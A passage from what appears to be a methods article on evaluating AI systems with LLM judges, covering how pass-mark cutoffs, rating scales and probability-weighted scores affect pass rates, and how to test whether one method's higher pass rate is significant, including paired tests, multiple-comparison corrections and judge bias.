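On a coarser scale, moving the cutoff by one level tends to change the pass rate more. Suppose the rubric had only five levels, and the judge gave a 4 wherever it now gives a 7 or 8, and a 5 wherever it now gives a 9 or 10. With a cutoff of 4, the pass rates would still be 70% and 55%. With a cutoff of 5, the next available cutoff, they would fall to 13% and 15%, because 34 of the new method's 60 texts would score exactly 4.

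### What happens on real benchmarks?

Researchers who keep the individual scores can try other cutoffs without calling the judge again. Huang and colleagues did this for EverydayBench, in which AI agents carry out 77 human-written tasks on the live web. The tasks cover eight areas of everyday life and work, such as shopping, travel and research. For each task, at least three people agreed on the components of a good result and described what would earn a 1, a 3 and a 5 on each. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores every component from 1 to 5, and the weighted average is converted to a percentage. The pass mark of 85% corresponds to an average of 4.25.

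Huang and colleagues moved the pass mark from 75% to 95% for 19 combinations of model and agent software, with 1,463 results in all. The table also shows one model, GPT-6 Sol, at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Pass mark | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, all 19 combinations | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Rank correlation with the order at 85% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
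| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 71% | 56% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | 62% | 58% | 39% | 19% | 6% |

As the pass mark rose, the pass rate fell from more than half to about one in 14, but the ranking changed little between pass marks of 75% and 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 had or shared the highest pass rate at every pass mark. At 85%, only five more results would have passed without the additional requirement that no component score below 3.

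The rankings are stable partly because pass rates vary widely, from 9% to 55% at the usual pass mark, and combinations that far apart rarely change places. Some agreement is also guaranteed because the rankings come from the same results, and anything that passes at 90% also passes at 85%.

The cutoff matters more when comparing two similar methods, as the two rows for GPT-6 Sol show. Medium effort passes more tasks than high effort at a cutoff of 75% (55 versus 48) but fewer at 85% (22 versus 30), because 33 of its results fall between the two cutoffs, compared with 18 for high effort. A researcher who used only one cutoff might conclude that extra reasoning hurts or that it helps, depending on which one they chose. Each setting ran once per task, so chance could account for either difference.

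Changing the cutoff can change the size of a lead even if the order stays the same. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, scores each answer by the share of expected claims it covers. Raising the required coverage from 50% to 75% barely changed the order of 20 models (rank correlation 0.965). But the best model's pass rate fell from 89.6% to 82.2%, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 55.8% to 40.2%, so the gap between them grew from 34 to 42 points.

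In other studies, the ranking depends on the cutoff. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often ten models invent references by scoring how closely each reference matches a real publication. Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 65 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.76. Eight models moved by at most one place. The other two moved much further, probably because one had an unusually large share of references scoring between 65 and 79 and the other had an unusually small share.

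*JevBench* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that 21 models give are consistent with each other, and counts a test as passed if the inconsistency is at most 0.05. The ranking of models was nearly the same for any limit from 0.03 to 0.1. At a limit of 0.2, the ranking's correlation with the original one fell to 0.60. One model rose 15 places because two thirds of its violations were between 0.05 and 0.2, and so counted as passes under the looser limit. Neither study used scores from an LLM judge, but the arithmetic is the same for any score with a cutoff.

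### Judges that use only a few of the scores

A ten-point scale has ten distinct cutoffs only if the judge uses all ten scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), several graders marked essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. On the 15 gradings used to compare the graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two different marks, 3.5 and 7.5. Any cutoff from 4 to 7.5 would have produced the same pass rate, and a cutoff of 8 would have failed every essay. The model's written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed that it used only two marks.

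*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found similar bunching when five open-weight models scored political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The models' scores did not follow the distribution that human comparisons implied, and different models bunched on different numbers. The same cutoff can therefore be strict with one judge and lenient with another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly notes that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale and another only three.

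On a scale from 0 to 100, models tend to give scores that are multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues suggest that training data may contribute to this pattern. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each. Even on a 100-point scale, many texts may therefore score exactly 70, so "at least 70" and "above 70" could give quite different rates.

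A judge's scores can also cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. In that paper, responses that had lost a comparison scored only slightly lower than the winners, so a cutoff of 7 would pass most of both groups.

### Do more levels help?

The evidence is mixed on whether a finer rating scale reduces ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had LLM judges score the two responses in each pair separately and counted how often both received the same score. Going from nine levels to 99 reduced ties from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, but ties rose slightly for GPT-4o, from 17% to 20%. If GPT-4o had made full use of the extra levels, ties would have almost disappeared.

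Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found a clearer benefit from finer scales. They compared the scores for two responses with the judge's verdict when it saw the responses side by side. A conflict occurs if the response with the higher score does not win, or if the scores are equal but the judge prefers one response. Conflicts became less common as the scale grew from 5 to 10 to 100 points. But a finer scale reduces conflicts partly by breaking ties, and even breaking ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts between equally scored responses.

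*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored information about users, instead supports a shorter scale. It tried rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples and chose five. All three judges gave the same score on 40.0% of samples with the five-point rubric and 34.5% with the six-point one. That is a difference of about two samples, and exact agreement tends to fall anyway when there are more scores to choose from. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges are less sensitive to the number of levels, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

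Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings judges closest to people. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order. The researchers then compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using an intraclass correlation that falls if one group is consistently harsher:

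| Scale | Human–model agreement | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best and the 0–10 scale worst, but this is weak evidence for replacing a ten-point rubric. All raters could use fractions such as 3.5, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many levels a judge can distinguish. The best scale varied between benchmarks. On MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers most resemble the explanations in the example, 0–10 did best, with agreement of 0.57 compared with 0.52 for 0–5, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The human raters may partly explain the 0–10 scale's poor overall result. The six men agreed with each other less on it than on the other two scales, and their agreement with the models dropped more than the women's did.

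The study provides better evidence that scores don't convert directly from one scale to another. Li and colleagues had each model score the same items on all three scales and rescaled the results to a common range. If the scale made no difference, agreement between the scales would be close to 1. It averaged 0.95 on a test of toxic language but 0.74 on MT-Bench. A team that changes its cutoff from 7 out of 10 to 70 out of 100 should therefore treat the new pass rate as a different measure and score the baseline's texts again on the new scale.

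### Scores from the judge's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one. Two texts can have the same most likely rating but very different probabilities:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Expected score | Chance of 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.70 | 60% |
| Text B | 5% | 55% | 40% | 7.35 | 95% |

If the judge always outputs its most likely rating, both texts get a 7. The expected score, which is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, separates them:

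expected score of text A = 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.70

Wang, Song and colleagues propose TrustJudge, which has the judge rate on a 100-point scale, averages the valid ratings weighted by their normalized probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts between separate scores and side-by-side verdicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs. Much of this improvement comes from using the probabilities at all, since G-Eval, an older method that also uses them, reached 15.77%.

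The scores became more consistent, but not much more accurate. Wang, Song and colleagues compared TrustJudge's scores and the ordinary ones with reference scores that people had verified. If TrustJudge were no improvement, its score would be the closer one 50% of the time. It was closer 45% to 57% of the time on a five-point scale, depending on the judge, and 52% to 56% on a 100-point scale.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found a larger gain on a different task, predicting which of two responses people preferred. The expected score did better than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and data sets. Using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84% to 88%. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings for the two responses tied, the expected scores picked the preferred response 72% of the time, so the probabilities contained information that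 the ratings lacked.

For a pass rate, the last column of the table is more useful than the expected score. The probabilities of 7, 8, 9 and 10 add up to the text's chance of passing, which the team would otherwise have to estimate from repeated calls. Averaging these chances over all 60 texts estimates the same long-run pass rate as single calls do, but without the variation from judge noise. If the team applies a cutoff to expected scores instead, it has to choose between 6.5 and 7, as it does with averages of repeated scores, and text A passes only at 6.5.

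The method has some practical limits:

- Not every provider gives users access to the probabilities.
- Some models split "10" into two pieces and output the "1" first, so the probability of "1" covers both ratings. Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 for this reason.
- If the judge writes an explanation before its rating, the probabilities apply only to that explanation, and another run might produce a different one. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that explanations narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on a nine-point scale.
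- A very confident judge puts nearly all the probability on one rating, so the expected score barely differs from it. Licht and colleagues saw this more often with the larger of two Llama models, although the weighted scores were still more accurate overall than direct ratings.

### How much information does a cutoff discard?

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a new method raises all of them by a small amount δ. The team can look for this improvement in the mean score or in the pass rate:

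1. The mean rises by δ and has a standard error of σ/√n, so the improvement is δ√n/σ standard errors.
2. The pass rate rises by about φδ/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the improvement is φδ√n/σ divided by √(p(1 − p)).
3. The second figure is φ/√(p(1 − p)) times the first. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of trials, squaring this ratio shows how much of the sample the pass rate effectively uses:

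relative efficiency = φ²/(p(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 70%, the cutoff lies 0.524 standard deviations below the mean, where the standard normal density φ is 0.348. The efficiency is 0.348²/(0.7 × 0.3), or 58%.

| Pass rate | Relative efficiency | Trials with the mean that are worth 60 with the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 38 |
| 70% | 58% | 35 |
| 90% | 34% | 21 |

At a pass rate of 70%, the team would need about 104 texts to detect a small improvement as reliably as it could by using the mean score of 60 texts. The loss of efficiency grows as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, and it is the same at 10% as at 90%.

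Scoring on only a few levels loses much less information than reducing the scores to pass or fail. Rounding scores to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to their variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points before rounding, the mean of the rounded scores keeps about 96% of the information. If the judge rounded to every second number, as on a five-point version of the scale, the mean would keep about 87%.

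These figures assume that the improvement raises every score equally. If a method mainly fixes texts that would otherwise fall just short of the cutoff, the improvement can show up more clearly in the pass rate than in the mean. The pass rate can also look more convincing by chance. In the invented data, the lead at a cutoff of 7 is about 1.7 times its standard error, while the difference in means is only 1.3 times its own. The cutoff of 7 happens to give the largest lead, so the result would be misleading if the team had chosen that cutoff after seeing the scores.

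### When is a cutoff the right measure?

A cutoff makes sense when it marks a real requirement. If the team will publish only explanations that score at least 7, it needs to know what share it can publish. Raising one explanation's score from 3 to 5 would improve the mean without giving the team another explanation it can publish.

The case for a cutoff is also strong when high scores stand for severe events. Suppose a judge rates the harm in a model's conversations from 1 to 10. One model scores 2 in every conversation. Another scores 1 in seven conversations out of eight and 9 in the eighth. Both have a mean of 2, but only the second causes serious harm, in 12.5% of its conversations. This difference appears in the pass rate but not in the mean.

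Another objection to the mean is that it treats the scores as equally spaced, while the rubric may establish only that a higher score is better, not by how much. Different spacing could reverse the order of two means, but in the invented data it would have to be extreme. The baseline leads only at a cutoff of 9, by one text, while the new method's leads at lower cutoffs add up to 23. The baseline would therefore have the higher mean only if the step from 8 to 9 counted more than 23 times as much as each of the other steps. The pass rate doesn't require equal spacing, but it treats a 7 and a 10 as equally good, which is also a strong assumption.

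Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, give a theoretical argument for two-level scoring when nobody has checked the judge against reference labels. If a pass/fail judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every method's texts, it will rank the methods correctly given enough data. The expected pass rate rises linearly with the true rate, so the ranking is correct even if the error rates are unknown. With three or more levels, the same conditions no longer guarantee a correct ranking.

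For example, suppose that all of one method's texts deserve a 2 out of 3, while 40% of another's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3. The second method has the higher true mean, 2.2 compared with 2. A judge that scores the 1s and 3s correctly but gives the 2s an average of 2.5 would reverse the order, with a mean of 2.5 for the first method and 2.2 for the second.

This argument only partly supports the team's cutoff, because the quality of its texts still varies within each of the two groups. A judge is more likely to pass a text that deserves a 10 than one that deserves a 7. If one method's good texts are mostly excellent and the other's are mostly just good enough, the judge's sensitivity will differ between the methods, and the pass rates can also rank them in the wrong order.

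## When does a higher pass rate show that one method beats another?

In the invented data, 42 of the new method's 60 texts passed, compared with 33 in a separate sample of 60 from the other method. This lead of 15 points is certain only for these samples. It falls just short of the usual standard for claiming that the new method would also do better in the long run under the same judge. To claim that the new method is better by a margin large enough to matter, the team would need an even larger lead or many more texts.

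### Testing two independent samples

Suppose that the two methods answered different questions, so that all 120 trials are independent. The usual two-proportion test assumes that both methods have the same long-run pass rate, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a lead this large:

1. If the rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate is 75/120, or 62.5%.
2. The variances of the two observed rates add up, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/60 + 1/60)), or 8.8 points.
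3. The lead of 15 points is therefore 1.70 standard errors.
4. Chance produces a difference of at least 1.70 standard errors, in one direction or the other, in 9% of experiments.

The last figure is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this lead is not significant.

An interval for the difference tells the team more than the p-value alone. Newcombe's interval, which *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* calls a "square-and-add" method, combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. These run from 57.5% to 80.1% for the new method and from 42.5% to 66.9% for the baseline. The lower end allows for the new method's rate being too high and the baseline's too low, and the upper end for the reverse:

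lower end = 15 − √((70 − 57.5)² + (66.9 − 55)²) = 15 − 17.3 = −2.3 points

upper end = 15 + √((80.1 − 70)² + (55 − 42.5)²) = 15 + 16.1 = 31.1 points

The textbook interval, 15 ± 1.96 standard errors, is almost the same here, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage falls far below 95% in small samples. They agree that Newcombe's interval is better but consider it harder to implement, although it takes only these two lines once the Wilson limits are known.

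Fisher's exact test does not rely on a bell-curve approximation. It holds the total at 75 passes and calculates how often a random division of the 120 texts into two groups of 60 would split the passes at least as unevenly as 42 to 33, which is 13% of the time. The test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but the rate is usually well below that, so the test misses more real differences. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that shows how cautious the test is. Half of Fisher's p-value, 6.6%, equals the Bayesian probability that the new method is worse, calculated after adding one fail to the new method's record and one pass to the baseline's.

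The team can instead give each method a uniform prior, draw many pairs of rates from Beta(43, 19) and Beta(34, 28), and count how often the new method's rate is higher, which happens in 95% of pairs. This corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only leads for the new method and gives p = 0.045, so the lead is significant at the 5% level only if a one-sided test is justified. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, considers one-sided tests appropriate for one-sided questions, but the team has to choose the direction in advance. If it waits to see which method is ahead, it will find a "significant" difference between equal methods 10% of the time.

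The 95% also depends on the prior, which treats very large differences between the methods as quite plausible. Suppose the team has found that new instructions change the pass rate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using that experience as the prior shrinks the estimated lead from 15 points to about 4 and lowers the probability that the new method is better to 80%.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

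Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant. The overlap here, from 57.5% to 66.9%, therefore doesn't prove that the difference is not significant, though readers often take it that way. If both rates have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The difference is already significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors, because independent errors partly cancel.

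If the baseline passes 33 texts, the two-proportion test becomes significant when the new method passes 44, but the Wilson intervals overlap until it passes 48. With 45 passes, for example, p is 0.02, but the intervals overlap between 63% and 67%.

Two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlap doesn't rule one out. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to reproducing a 5% test. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, a study of AI models on a licensing exam, gives a Wilson interval for each model but warns readers not to use overlap as a formal comparison.

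### A lead that is not significant is not a tie

A p-value of 0.09 doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The best estimate of the difference is still 15 points, and a true lead of 30 points fits the data about as well as no lead. There are too few trials to tell these possibilities apart.

To show that the methods are practically equal, the team would have to choose a range of differences too small to matter, say −5 to +5 points, and then obtain an interval that lies entirely within that range. An interval 33 points wide can't fit, whatever the observed difference.

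### When both methods answer the same questions

If both methods answer the same 60 questions, the team can compare them question by question, and most of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the verdicts differ. If the methods are equally good, each such question is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Suppose that 12 questions are passed only by the new method and 3 only by the baseline. The chance that 15 tosses give three or fewer heads is

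(1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/2¹⁵ = 576/32,768 = 1.8%

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.035, so the lead is significant. But the same totals can also come from 15 questions that favor the new method and 6 that favor the baseline, and then p is 0.078. All the splits in the table give 42 passes against 33:

| Only new method passes | Only baseline passes | Both pass | Neither passes | Exact p | Mid-p |
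|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 6 | 27 | 12 | 0.078 | 0.052 |
| 19 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The fourth row is roughly what the team would see if the two methods' results on each question were unrelated, and its p-values are close to those from the tests for independent samples. In the rows above it, the methods tend to pass the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. In the last row, each method tends to pass the questions the other fails, which is unlikely for two versions of the same model.

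The effect also shows in the standard error. With b questions passed only by the new method and c only by the baseline, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For the split of 12 and 3, the paired standard error is 6.2 points, compared with 8.7 for independent samples, and the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 27 points. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra trials, and recommends pairing wherever practicable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared prompts on the same documents, rejects the unpaired test for such data as invalid and less powerful.

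The mid-p column comes from a less cautious version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and pass rates. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.1%, well below the permitted 5%. The mid-p test averaged 3.7% and exceeded 5% in none of the combinations. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against the exact test.

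A third version divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a bell curve. For the split of 15 and 6, it gives 9/√21 = 1.96 and a p-value just under 0.05, so the same data are significant by this version but not by the other two. The versions can disagree in large samples too. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a lead of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by the bell-curve version and 0.054 by the exact one. A team should choose its version before it sees the data, but a conclusion that depends on the choice is weak even then.

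All three versions assume that the questions are independent. Related questions can break this assumption if one model's advantage is concentrated in a few subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found that the fourth-ranked model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth no longer looked secure once the analysis accounted for grouping by subject.

### What published totals leave open

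Leaderboards usually report only each model's total. In Huang and colleagues' results for EverydayBench, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 42 of 77 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 38. Every model attempted the same tasks, so the comparison calls for a paired test, but that test requires the results for each task.

The totals for these two rows are enough to show that Fable 5.1's four-task lead is not significant at the 0.05 level. The exact p-value is lowest, at 2/2⁴ = 0.125, if the models disagreed on only four tasks and Fable 5.1 passed all four. It is 0.73 if they disagreed on as many tasks as the totals allow. With this test, a lead of five tasks or fewer can never be significant at that level.

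The totals are much less conclusive for GPT-5.6 Sol. It passed 33 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42, so p could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.36. The leaderboard also lists pass rates for five types of task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one more lookup task than Opus 5.5, so it must have passed at least one task that Opus failed. Applying the same reasoning to all five types puts p between 0.012 and 0.31, so readers still can't tell whether Opus 5.5's lead is significant.

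*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, had the same problem with published scores for nine models and tested them as if they came from independent samples. This is cautious if the models tend to do badly on the same questions, as they usually do, so some of the non-significant gaps could be significant in a paired test.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 413 legal questions, reports how many questions each pair of models next to each other in its ranking disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus failed, so Opus leads by 13 questions (p = 0.17). Grok 4.3 leads GPT-5.4-mini by only 11 questions, but the p-value is lower (0.12) because those two models disagreed on only 51 questions, compared with 91 for Opus and GPT-5.5. Two of the 12 neighboring pairs differ significantly.

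### Borrowed baselines

A team may take its baseline pass rate from another paper instead of running the old method itself. Treating that figure as exact understates the uncertainty in the comparison. If the team compares its own 70% from 60 trials with a fixed target of 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/60), or 6.4 points, and the p-value is 0.02. But if the 55% also came from 60 trials, it has its own sampling error, and the correct p-value is 0.09.

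When both samples are the same size, ignoring the baseline's error makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2. A test that should produce false positives 5% of the time then produces them 17% of the time.

Miller's formula for separately reported scores takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors to get the standard error of the difference. The team can use it even if the other paper tested different questions, as long as that paper reports its standard error or number of trials. If the 55% came from 1,000 trials, its uncertainty raises p only from 0.020 to 0.023. The team has to treat the two samples as independent unless the other paper published its verdict on each question. The formula can't correct for a different judge or different test conditions.

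Comparing many new methods with a single baseline run is also risky. If that run scores low by chance, every new method looks better by comparison, and several apparent successes may come from that one low score.

### The best of ten variants

Teams seldom try only one new set of instructions. Suppose that the team writes ten, none of which improves on the baseline's long-run rate of 55%, and tests each on its own 60 texts. Each observed rate has a standard error of 6.4 points. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the expected rate of the best variant is

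55% + 1.54 × 6.4 points = 65%

The team would report a ten-point improvement that doesn't exist. In about one case in eight, the best variant would reach 70% or more. If the team tests the best variant against 60 baseline texts as if it were the only one tried, it will find a significant lead about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it had tried only one variant.

The best variant's expected pass rate rises slowly with the number of variants, to 67% for the best of 20. The inflation is smaller if the variants' results are correlated, for example because they answered the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected rate for the best of ten is 62%.

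Outsiders often can't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier research that found Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a comparison platform before a release and published the best. Variants of one model tend to succeed on the same questions, so 27 of them raise the lead required for significance only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how similar they are. Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of similarity, how many hidden variants a developer could have tried with the published lead still being significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads between neighboring ranks were not significant even without any selection.

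Ranking honest results from different developers has the same effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks on which two entries shared the lead with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, picked the entry that scored highest on them, and measured how far that score exceeded the entry's score on all 500 tasks. Scaled to the full benchmark, the excess was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

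Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leading model's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.4 points across 14 benchmarks before the correction and 0.7 points after it.

The simplest remedy is a fresh sample. The team chooses its best variant from the first round, then generates 60 new texts with that variant and 60 with the baseline, on new questions, and reports only the second round. Any luck that helped the variant win the first round doesn't carry over, so a variant with a long-run rate of 55% will score 55% on average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise advises researchers who choose among prompts for labelling texts to use separate data for the choice and for the final estimate. This applies even though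 no model is being trained, because choosing among prompts favors those that scored well by chance.

### Many measures and many cutoffs

Selection can also happen within a single experiment. If a team compares two equally good methods on 20 independent measures, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. A team can also choose among cutoffs. In the invented data, p is 0.09 at a cutoff of 7, but 0.25 at 6 and 0.46 at 8. Choosing the best of several cutoffs inflates the evidence less than choosing the best of several independent measures, because the results at each cutoff come from the same scores.

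If a team has several comparisons to report, it can correct for their number. The three common methods give different results for the 12 neighboring pairs in *Legal Research Bench*, whose two smallest p-values are 0.001 and 0.006:

- Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The limit is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so only the first difference remains significant.
- Holm's method applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/11 to the next, and so on until one fails. It is never stricter than Bonferroni's method, but here the second p-value also exceeds its limit of 0.0045.
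- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on, and accepts everything up to the last one that meets its limit. The second limit is 0.0083, so both differences remain.

The first two methods keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false findings but limits their expected share among the significant results to 5%. It suits a long list of comparisons better than a single headline claim. If the team in the example had planned two main comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.025, and the paired test's p-value of 0.035 would no longer be significant.

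Most findings can remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 shared tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including some of less than 4 points. The paper used graded scores instead of pass or fail, and the models differed widely in ability.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the team counts every comparison it made, including those it left out of the paper. If the team didn't keep count, it can restore confidence in the result only by comparing the methods again on a fresh sample.

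### Why significant results exaggerate

With 60 texts per method, a lead has to reach about 17 or 18 points before it becomes significant. If the true lead is smaller than that, every significant result overstates it. The table assumes a baseline with a long-run rate of 55% and approximates the difference between the observed rates with a bell curve:

| True lead | Chance of a significant lead | Average observed lead when significant |
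|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 22 points |
| 15 points | 40% | 23 points |
| 30 points | 97% | 31 points |

A team that publishes only significant results would report about the same lead whether the true difference was 5 points or 15. If it was 5, the published lead would be more than four times too large, and about one in 14 significant results would favor the wrong method. A lead of 22 points from such a small experiment is therefore likely to be smaller when the experiment is repeated, even if the team did nothing wrong.

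The same thing happens when an automated system repeatedly changes its own instructions and keeps each change that seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a harmful change whose measurement error is as large as the harm. If the change lowers the pass rate by 5 points and the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the system will accept it 16% of the time. When accepted, it will appear to raise the rate by 2.6 points on average.

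### Better by a margin that matters

With enough trials, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. If two methods pass 56% and 55% of 20,000 texts each, p is 0.04, but few teams would rewrite their instructions to gain one more pass per hundred texts.

Before the experiment, the team has to decide how large a lead would count as a worthwhile improvement. It might require a minimum lead because the new instructions make every answer longer and more expensive. If that minimum is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie above 5, not just above zero. The interval from independent samples starts at −2.3 points, so it doesn't support a claim of any lead. In the paired case with 12 questions against 3, the interval starts at about 3 points, which supports the claim that the new method has a higher long-run pass rate under this judge, but not that its lead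 is at least 5 points. With independent samples of 60, the observed lead would have to be about 22 points to support a lead of at least 5.

Sometimes a new method only has to be not much worse than the old one. If the new instructions halved the cost of each answer, the team might accept a loss of up to 5 points. The claim that the loss is smaller than this margin is called a non-inferiority claim, and it requires the whole interval to lie above −5. Newcombe's interval does, so the data support non-inferiority even though they don't show that the new method is better. This conclusion holds only if the team set the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that fits it.

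The choice of interval formula can change the conclusion when the result is close to the non-inferiority margin. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of antibiotic trials with five formulas. The textbook interval showed non-inferiority in 170 of 216 cases and Newcombe's in 165.

If the margin is defined by human judgments, the team also has to allow for the judge's errors. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% for both methods, a true improvement of 5 percentage points appears as 3.5.

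## Could the judge or the test conditions have produced the lead?

A significance test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a lead, but it can't show that the new method is better. The judge may score that method's texts more leniently, or the experiment may give it more opportunities to succeed.

### How unequal errors create a lead

Suppose that careful human raters would pass 36 of the 60 texts from each method in the invented data. The judge could still arrive at 42 and 33 passes:

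| | Good texts the judge passed | Bad texts the judge passed | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 34 of 36 | 8 of 24 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Baseline | 31 of 36 | 2 of 24 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The new method's entire nine-text lead comes from the judge's errors. The judge wrongly passes six more bad texts from the new method than from the baseline, and wrongly fails three fewer good ones.

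Equal accuracy on both methods doesn't prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful output in 50% of attempts, and a judge that is right about 80% of each system's outputs. Their figures imply that the judge flags 76% of system A's harmful outputs and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for system B. The expected observed rates are

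system A: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%

system B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

More trials make this false difference more likely to be statistically significant. In a two-proportion test, it would be significant in about a third of experiments with 60 outputs per system, almost nine in ten with 250, and nearly all with 1,000.

A judge can even reverse the true order of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two models on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, where answers can be checked against a key. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. But it scored 12.7 points below Qwen when Mistral Large judged the answers, and 11.5 points below when Gemma 4 31B did. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the results from either judge alone would have supported the false conclusion that Qwen was better.

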